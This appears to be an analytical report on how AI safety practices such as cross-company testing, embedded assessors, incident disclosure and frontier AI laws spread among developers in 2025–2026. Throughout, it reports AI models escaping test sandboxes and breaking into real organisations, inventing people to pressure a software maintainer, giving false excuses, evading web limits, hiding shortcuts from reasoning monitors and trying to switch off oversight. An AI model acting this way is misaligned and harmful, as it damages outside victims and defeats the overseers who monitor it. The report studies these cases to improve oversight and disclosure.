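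In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of how often models invent facts, whereas its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to go along with simulated misuse. All the models had already been released, so the tests could not affect that decision, but each company could see which problems its rival had found that its own tests had missed. Social learning requires this kind of information, which no developer had when it adopted a safety framework.

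Most outside testing at this stage had a more basic weakness. Outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). But a model can do harm months earlier, while the company is using it internally. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its models, which a tester cannot learn from the model alone. And models increasingly recognise tests, so their behaviour during tests may be misleading. The Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to internal use, and OpenAI said the testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

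Outside testing is also easy to reverse. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to give its latest model to the British institute for testing in September 2026. People in Britain feared that only Washington would review frontier models. Later that month, Anthropic was preparing to give a different outsider more access than any developer had previously announced.

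### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded assessor belongs to another organisation but works inside a company, using its equipment and some of its internal records. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of these assessors "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*), and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. On 12 September Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same.

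Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had started work. Anthropic had already brought in SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. OpenAI named its four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

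The six METR staff at Anthropic have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives the terms of publication, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the narrower terms of its pilot. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six at OpenAI, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Apollo's publication terms. The table compares the three arrangements.

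| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks, with a fuller assessment planned for 2027 |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models and selected alignment tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| What the company can remove | Narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model designs | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
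| Further limits | Anthropic cannot veto publication | Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

All three assessors may explain how redactions affected their work. Transluce will also give its complete findings, including what the public cannot see, to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company.

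OpenAI's other two arrangements are with METR and Goodfire. METR will set its own priorities as it looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire, by contrast, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks more like contract work.

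OpenAI's programme has more assessors than Anthropic's but falls well short of Altman's promise. Transluce describes its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

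### Copying, common causes or preparation?

Altman made his promise a month before Anthropic's announcement, so OpenAI was publicly committed before METR's arrangement became known. The fact that Anthropic's announcement came 32 days before OpenAI's is therefore weak evidence of who influenced whom. If there was copying, it happened in September.

The September pledges are good evidence of copying. Altman made his less than two weeks after Amodei's, in direct response to it, and promised the same "employee-like" access. Two companies are unlikely to choose that wording independently. Amodei had also proposed that every frontier developer do the same. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), Elon Musk, who leads xAI, supported the idea.

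But both companies were also reacting to the same events. That summer, OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and from late August further cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions became public every week or two. According to NPR, Altman made his promise after details of the attack had shaken the field. Both companies had also signed a White House accord that called for outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presented its November programme as meeting that commitment and did not mention Altman's earlier promise.

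The attack was general evidence of danger, but it also strengthened the case for a particular remedy, embedded assessors. Apollo argued that the trouble arose well before the model was finished, so nobody testing only the final version could have caught it. Apollo stands to gain from that argument, since it had spent the previous couple of months preparing to become an embedded assessor. The reasoning is still sound, but it doesn't show that embedded assessors would have caught the problem.

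In early 2026, a METR staff member with inside access spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR published a summary, so OpenAI could learn from the result too. Social learning is therefore a more plausible motive here than it was for safety frameworks, though one exercise at one company is little evidence on which to base a whole programme.

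With their pledges, Anthropic and OpenAI were formalising relationships they already had with outside testers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR (2026) also reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report that spring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR began another assessment at Anthropic on 12 August, a month before the pledges, with access to training metrics and interviews with researchers. OpenAI had worked with Apollo on several studies and with METR on a test of its monitoring.

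The most likely explanation combines all three causes. Earlier projects made embedded assessment practical, and the incidents made some response urgent. Rivalry probably explains why Altman promised as much as Amodei had, and why OpenAI's terms fell short of that promise. A company can match a competitor's pledge in a day, but it has to negotiate access, security and publication separately with each assessor. The shortfall will look like a first stage if the fuller assessments planned for 2027 go ahead with much better access, and like decoupling if they don't.

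METR resembles the drug company Lederle more closely here than it did in the spread of safety frameworks. It had inside access to both companies and was publicly arguing for more access. Assessors are also starting to form a profession. Transluce, for example, will document its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a body for organisations that assess AI. Future similarities between developers may therefore come from the normative pressure that DiMaggio and Powell described, without any developer copying another.

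### How independent are the assessors?

Under the new arrangements, assessors get much more of the access that King and Lenox's "informed outsiders" would need, but independence is harder to arrange. The Future of Life Institute found that payment from developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compromised the independence of some outside testing. Anthropic does not pay METR, and Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace.

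Gyges argues that METR lacks the independence and staff to be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside. Anthropic can also withdraw any authority METR has over it. An assessor that loses access can only tell the public, whereas nuclear inspectors could turn to a regulator with the power to close a plant.

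Even that depends on what the company lets the reviewer publish. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reported on 20 October that Anthropic could veto their review or remove any part of it, under terms that predated the new arrangement, though it removed nothing. Two weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared without most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For that assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much wider right than the one it had announced in October.

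Anthropic defended the redactions by saying the missing details could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, since the assessment was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and helping others speed up theirs would work against the purpose of a safety review. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR could still publish its main conclusions and indicate where missing evidence mattered, so readers learned more than they would have without METR, but they had to take much of it on trust.

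### Late system cards and alleged breaches

The clearest sign of decoupling in testing is a model released before its test results are published. OpenAI released deep research on 2 February 2025 but published the system card, with its warning about biological threats, more than three weeks later. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later, saying the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI took about six weeks to publish a card for Grok 4. A late card doesn't prove that the tests were late, but it prevents outsiders from checking the results when users first face the risk.

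The Midas Project, the campaign group that tracked the Seoul pledge, makes more serious allegations. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* sets out the group's cases against four companies.

The case against xAI is the simplest. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a coding model. Gallagher answers that loss of control may be a greater danger in a model that acts on its own, as coding models do. Grok 4.1 Thinking later lied 49% of the time, just inside the limit, but the score alone can't show whether the model became more honest or xAI just aimed for the number.

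In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project says that under OpenAI's own framework, this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour the developer did not intend. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It also acknowledged that it had no robust way to measure that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both judged the wording clear. Nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to settle the question before release.

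Google's framework called for new evaluations when an update materially improved performance. In February 2026 an updated version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first said that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, then said that further tests had confirmed it was safe to launch. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card. Based on the timing, The Midas Project suspected that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If Google did run the extra tests, it failed only to publish the results on time.

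The allegation against Anthropic is that, before California's safety law took effect, it wrote a separate and thinner framework to comply with the law, so its more detailed promises remained voluntary. Gallagher reports no reply from Anthropic on this point, but quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design its original policy. Karnofsky described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because the opposite finding could have forced a costly slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had given in. Any developer that grades its own tests has the same incentive to report that its systems lack these capabilities.

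Gallagher sees a consistent pattern in these cases, but the cases cannot show how often developers break their rules. The Midas Project, as a watchdog, collects failures much as the business press collects successes, and it does not count the releases that went as promised. Its method is also more likely to catch companies that disclose more. Critics could accuse xAI of breaking its honesty limit only because xAI had published both the limit and the score. They would have nothing to check if a developer had published no framework or system card.

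## How did the disclosure of incidents spread?

A developer can start testing its models within weeks of seeing a rival do it, but it can disclose an incident only after it has had one and detected it. Companies also have more to lose from disclosure than from testing. A company that reports a break-in by its own model admits to customers and regulators that it lost control, while its rivals learn about a fault they may share. Because disclosure hurts the company that makes it but benefits everyone, we should expect companies to disclose too little and often wait for someone else to go first.

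Disclosing an incident probably hurts a company less once another company has disclosed one. The second company can present its incident as similar to the first or less serious. Disclosure may also bring some useful publicity, since an incident shows how capable a model is. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, some commentators wondered whether the incidents of summer 2026 were a stunt to advertise the models' capabilities.

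How much a disclosure hurts a developer also depends on who is to blame and who reads the report. The developer can blame customers when they misuse a model, but can blame only itself when the model misbehaves on its own. A confidential report to a government protects the company's reputation but may lead to regulation.

### Misuse by customers

In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed accounts belonging to five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. That May, OpenAI reported on five covert campaigns to sway public opinion. Google described government-backed hackers' use of Gemini in January 2025, and Anthropic published a report on misuse of Claude in April. In August Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them, and in November it reported the Chinese break-ins.

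The practice of disclosing incidents is older than the models of OpenAI's rivals, so they may not have got the idea from OpenAI. Security companies have published reports on hackers for many years, and Google bought one of the best known, Mandiant, in 2022. Meta had long reported on covert campaigns on its social networks, and Ben Nimmo investigated them there before doing the same work at OpenAI. His move looks like an example of DiMaggio and Powell's normative pressure. The hackers are also a common cause of the disclosures, since the same groups try several companies' models.

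Reports of misuse are also fairly flattering, because in each case the developer caught the offender. They cannot show how many offenders it missed.

### From Hugging Face to Anthropic

Before 2026, developers mostly reported their models' misbehaviour in system cards, and the misbehaviour took place inside a test. For example, OpenAI's system card for o1 described the model trying to switch off its oversight during a test. But in the summer of 2026, models under test attacked real organisations.

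Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know which model was behind the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how a security alert on 19 July led the company to its own models, which were taking a test of hacking ability with reduced safeguards. They had escaped onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face while looking for the test's answers. OpenAI connected the models to the breach on 20 July, told Hugging Face, and disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

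Hugging Face's announcement of the breach left OpenAI with little choice but to disclose its part in it. Once OpenAI knew the source of the attack, staying quiet would have meant hiding it from Hugging Face, which was publicly looking for it, and investigators might have traced the attack anyway. But OpenAI also revealed details that Hugging Face was unlikely to discover. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that the models had entered four accounts on four other services. Its technical report in August added that they had read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

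OpenAI could have known much sooner. One of its teams had noticed in late May that agents were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. By OpenAI's account, the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what this meant. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning but was not running them on these tests. It later ran its current monitors on the records and concluded that they would have raised the alarm more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

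The next disclosure is the clearest case of one developer influencing another in the record of any AI safety practice so far. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company explains that it began searching its own tests because of what OpenAI had disclosed. It started on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three break-ins:

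- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

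The earliest incident happened in April. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet. It disclosed the incidents on 30 July and encouraged other developers to run similar searches. Its explanation of why it searched is credible, partly because Anthropic was effectively admitting that it had not looked properly before.

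The search was not strictly imitation, because OpenAI had shown that a model could escape from a test and attack an outsider without its developer noticing, which gave any developer running similar tests a reason to check. Anthropic's decision to publish is harder to explain. It may have wanted to warn others, followed OpenAI's example, or feared that the story would leak. It also published after OpenAI, and its post listed several ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's. For instance, Claude had gone through a connection left open by mistake, whereas OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw.

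### The UK institute and Meta

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found its incident without any developer prompting it to look. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

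AISI is a public body with a duty to look for such behaviour, so it risked less by disclosing it than a company would. The report was still embarrassing, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, had no monitoring designed to watch the tests in real time, and admitted that it had been slow to reconsider this setup as models improved. The most serious conduct was Claude's, so AISI's disclosure also meant that Anthropic could not choose whether to make it public.

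Meta's disclosure came a day later, and its motives are the least clear. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cited unnamed sources who said Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company. Security Affairs' *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing* reports that Meta confirmed an incident later the same day. The press report may have forced Meta to disclose the incident, or Meta may already have been preparing a statement.

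Meta's incident had the same origin as Anthropic's. Both companies had used an outside tester, Irregular, whose test environment had an open internet connection. Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue", according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), and Irregular told Meta about it, according to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*. Anthropic had alerted Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular had begun its own investigation by the time Anthropic published. So the most likely chain runs from OpenAI to Anthropic to Irregular to Meta, though the last step depends on when Irregular told Meta, which neither company has made public.

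In its statement, Meta described its model's attack as similar to "previously reported instances with other companies". A company that discloses third can use this comparison to share the embarrassment with the companies that disclosed earlier.

### Later searches, and a different kind of mistake

In August, gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR led Anthropic to a fourth break-in that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried it out in January, during a set of tests the search had overlooked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. An automated scan of about 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found nothing else as serious.

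On 9 October Anthropic reported a set of less serious cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal tests, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

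Anthropic presented this report as part of a plan to publish more often on its models' behaviour, outside the usual system cards. That suggests disclosure was becoming routine at Anthropic.

The incident Google disclosed on 13 October had no outside victim. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that in a small training run, Google penalized the model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. A model trained this way may learn to stop mentioning shortcuts rather than stop taking them. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, while signs of them in the model's answers rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4%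 by the end. Mentions of shortcuts hardly changed in a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, so the penalty was probably the cause.

No outsider could have discovered this, so Google's disclosure was voluntary in a way that OpenAI's was not. Google also had little to lose by disclosing it, because the run was not part of any product and the result supported Google's existing policy of not penalising what models write in their reasoning. Google published the finding in the safety report for a new model, so the model's release date explains the timing better than Anthropic's report four days earlier does. The finding is still valuable to rivals, especially OpenAI, which now relies on monitors that read its models' reasoning.

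| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | July 2026 | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face's security team, then an alert at OpenAI |
| Three break-ins by Claude models | From April 2026 | 30 July | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Attacks during AISI's test | 25 to 28 July 2026 | 4 August | A security alert at AISI |
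| Break-in by Meta's model | Not public | 5 August | A notice from Irregular; a press report on the day |
| Fourth break-in by a Claude model | January 2026 | 9 September | Preparation for METR's review |
| Claude's actions on real websites | Before 9 October 2026 | 9 October | Anthropic's review of its tests and internal use |
| Google's penalised reasoning | Not public | 13 October | Google's analysis of an earlier training run |

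The dates help to distinguish organisations influencing each other from organisations reacting separately to a common shock. OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI and Meta all disclosed incidents within 15 days, but the break-ins had begun at least six months earlier. If developers had been disclosing incidents as they happened, Anthropic's first report would have come out in the winter. The cluster in late July and early August therefore comes more from a surge in searching and publishing than from worse behaviour at the time. Law did not cause the cluster, since the incidents fell outside California's disclosure rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

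Developers also decide how to classify an incident. In July, Anthropic mostly blamed the test set-up, because Claude had been told that it had no internet access and mistook real systems for part of the exercise. There is reason to treat that kind of explanation with care. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's test in a simulation and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were not real. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

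Those experiments concern AISI's test, in which internet access was intentional, so they do not show that Anthropic misjudged its own incidents. Anthropic was harsher about Mythos 5's conduct in the AISI test, calling it "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). But a developer that accepts a model's excuse too readily could record misbehaviour as a configuration fault, and might then see no reason to report it.

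### What must developers tell governments?

California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act now require developers to report some incidents. SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how signatories can meet the Act's duty to report serious incidents. The table gives the main terms of SB 53 and the code.

| | SB 53, as signed in 2025 | EU code of practice |
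|---|---|---|
| What counts | Theft of or tampering with model weights that causes death or injury; loss of control that does so; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Death or serious harm to health; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches; violations of fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |
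| Time limit | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm, followed by updates and a final report |
| Who receives the report | California's Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public sees | An anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027 | The code does not require publication |

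SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody. The law's clause on deception comes closest to covering it, because the models got around OpenAI's controls, but lawyers could dispute whether the models deceived OpenAI and whether the risk of catastrophe was materially higher. OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to models still in training.

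The EU code fits the summer's incidents better because it covers cybersecurity breaches. Its five-day limit would have given Anthropic until 29 July, one day before it told the public, to report the break-ins it identified on 24 July. It is uncertain whether the limit applied, because the AI Act regulates models on the European market and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype. OpenAI did sell GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the attack.

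Nobody outside the two authorities can yet say how many reports developers have filed. California keeps individual reports confidential and need not publish a summary until 2027, and the EU has no equivalent summary. This is especially awkward for SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law's purpose as giving governments better evidence about AI risks, and argues that California must make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. SB 53 has not yet done that, since it missed the best-documented incidents of its first year.

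We know about confidential reports only when someone mentions them publicly. AISI briefed the British authorities, including the National Cyber Security Centre, on the day it discovered its incident, according to Pinsent Masons. Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases in its October report and notified each agency involved. In Anthropic's case, disclosure seems to have led to government action rather than the reverse, since IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) links the report to a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems.

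Even legislators may know little about an incident, as Meta's case shows. On 7 August Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to ask whether the company had told any federal agency about its incident. She also asked whether any other Meta model had ever gained unauthorised access to outside systems and, if so, why Meta had not disclosed it. She called for federal rules on disclosure and gave Meta until 7 September to reply.

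### Can the Bass model describe disclosure?

The Bass model assumes that every firm that has not adopted a practice could do so tomorrow. For disclosure, the adoption hazard is the product of three chances:

disclosure hazard = chance of having an incident × chance of finding it × chance of publishing it

Rivals' disclosures can make a developer more likely to find its own incidents and to publish them. OpenAI's announcement clearly raised Anthropic's chance of finding its incidents, and may have made publishing them easier. But a developer that has had no incidents has none to disclose, however many rivals have disclosed theirs.

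A developer's chance of having an incident to disclose depends heavily on how much testing it does. Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or one in about 47,000. At the same rate, a developer that had done 100,000 such runs would have an 88% chance of at least one incident, compared with 19% for 10,000 runs and 2% for 1,000. The true rates surely differ, because all three incidents came from one faulty set-up and the models varied in ability. Still, someone fitting a Bass curve would count the smallest of these developers as slow to adopt disclosure when it probably had nothing to disclose.

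A developer can also report one incident and hide the next, and the Bass model would still count it as an adopter. A better measure would be the share of known incidents that a developer publishes and how quickly it publishes them. Outsiders cannot calculate that share because they don't see the incidents a developer withholds. Embedded assessors could, if their agreements let them see incident records and publish the totals.

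Three developers are too few to fit a curve. It would make more sense to model how the practice of searching for incidents spread than how disclosure spread, since a developer can start a search whenever it likes. But companies don't always announce their searches, particularly when they find nothing.

### How to read silence

According to Blunt Rochester, the attacks by OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's models were the first to be publicly confirmed. As of early August, Google DeepMind, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek had reported no such attacks. Economists have a well-known argument for treating such silence as a sign of guilt. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considered a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it. Sellers with the best products will reveal their quality, so buyers will assume that the silent ones are worse than average. The best of the silent sellers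 then have a reason to reveal their quality too, and this continues until only the worst stay silent.

The argument depends on buyers knowing that the seller has something to reveal. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed that it fails otherwise, because buyers can't tell a silent firm with bad news from a firm with no news. Buyers have the same problem with AI developers, since a silent developer may have had no incident, may have missed one, or may have found one and kept it secret. OpenAI was silent for about eight weeks after one of its teams saw the first signs, and Anthropic for months after its first break-in, apparently because neither understood what had happened.

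Suppose that half of all developers have had a serious incident. If a developer with an incident has a 20% chance of finding it and a 50% chance of then publishing it, it will stay silent 90% of the time. The chance that a silent developer has had an incident is therefore 47%, barely below the initial 50%. If both chances are 90%, the figure falls to 16%. If a developer with the same 90% chance of finding an incident truthfully announces that it found none, the chance that it has had one is 9%.

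A lack of reported incidents is therefore reassuring only if the developer is known to search hard and publish what it finds. For this reason, Anthropic's statement that it had scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious is useful evidence, although Anthropic ran the scan itself and its first search had missed one incident in four. If a developer has never described a search, outsiders can infer almost nothing from its lack of reports.

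## How much of the spread is the work of governments?

Companies adopt management fads voluntarily. No law required quality circles, so American manufacturers could drop them within a few years. Developers of frontier models have less freedom. California can fine a large developer that has no safety framework, and in June 2026 the federal government showed that it could take a model off the market. But most of the safety practices are older than these powers, so governments may have caused less of the spread than their current authority suggests.

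### What the laws require

SB 53 places its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must publish a safety framework explaining, among other things, how it sets capability thresholds, protects model weights and handles the risks of using its models internally. It must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any significant change, with reasons, within 30 days. With each new frontier model it must publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks. California's attorney general can seek a penalty if the company breaks its own framework or makes false statements about those risks.

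New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 2027. The European Union's AI Act is also binding, and its code of practice sets out one way to comply. A company can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did in July 2025, but it must then satisfy the EU's AI Office in some other way.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
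|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Size of model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations, or any model the AI Office designates |
| What the public sees | The framework, with redactions, and a report on each new frontier model | Much the same | Summaries, where publication helps to assess or reduce the risk |
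| Outside evaluation | Developers disclose whether they used it | Developers disclose whether they used it | Required, unless the model resembles one already considered safe or the developer can find no suitable evaluator |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

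Illinois approved a similar law, S.B. 315, in 2026. It goes further than California's and New York's laws by requiring outside evaluation, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute.

A company with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in Europe, but only up to $1 million per violation in California. A developer of that size would hardly notice a $1 million fine. It would probably care more about a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules, so even California's law works partly through reputation.

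### Who copied whom?

Broadly, companies wrote frameworks first and legislators copied them. Twelve developers had published one before Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. That summer, while states were debating their own transparency laws, Anthropic also published a proposed law and offered it to legislators as a model.

Bills that would have required much more than companies were already doing tended to fail. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the later bills that CSIS examined in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan contained that duty. Legislators in California and New York wrote compulsory outside evaluation into their bills and then removed it, in New York after fierce opposition. The laws that passed mostly mirror industry practice. If that practice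 spread by imitation, the legislators who borrowed it added no independent judgement that it works.

But most of the frameworks came after the threat of legislation. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, when only Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks. The bill called for a written safety protocol, so the other ten developers had some reason to expect they might soon need one. Publishing early could also have helped them argue that legislation was unnecessary, or influence what it said.

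CSIS describes the result as "coevolution" between governments and companies. The same few companies commented on every proposal, and some of the same experts and campaign groups worked on several of them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for instance, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU code. Of the people who worked with Ziosi on the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, one writer has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These shared experts and staff moves exert the normative pressure that DiMaggio and Powell described, on officials as well as companies.

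State legislatures also copy one another. An early version of the RAISE Act covered models that had cost at least $100 million to train. The final version uses the same combination as California's SB 53, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Both laws count a risk as catastrophic at 50 deaths, whereas earlier bills had set the threshold at 100. A bill in Massachusetts has the same figures. Nothing about AI makes $500 million or 50 deaths a natural threshold, so legislators almost certainly took the numbers from SB 53.

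Once in force, a law might get companies that had held out to adopt a safety framework, but the American laws seem to have done little of this. Using public estimates of training compute from May 2026, CSIS counted only three models above 10^26 operations, from xAI and OpenAI. That count must be too low, because developers rarely publish their training compute and Anthropic wrote a framework specifically to comply with SB 53. Even so, every leading American developer already had a framework, and the best-known holdouts were French or Chinese.

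The EU's limit is ten times lower, which by the same estimates added about fifteen models to the three. The EU law therefore also covers smaller companies such as Mistral, and it has the best chance of changing a holdout's behaviour. But outsiders are least likely to see this law's effect, because developers have to publish only a summary of their frameworks, or sometimes nothing.

American politics in 2025 provides a rough test of how much the frameworks depended on government pressure. President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety in January, and the hosts of the Paris summit in February had dropped the word "safety" from its name. Companies still published seven more frameworks in February and March, which they should not have done if they had been acting mainly to please Washington. But the developers had promised frameworks in Seoul, and pressure from the EU and California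 was growing as federal pressure eased. The test therefore counts against federal coercion, but not against the influence of governments in general.

### Does the law fix an unproven practice in place?

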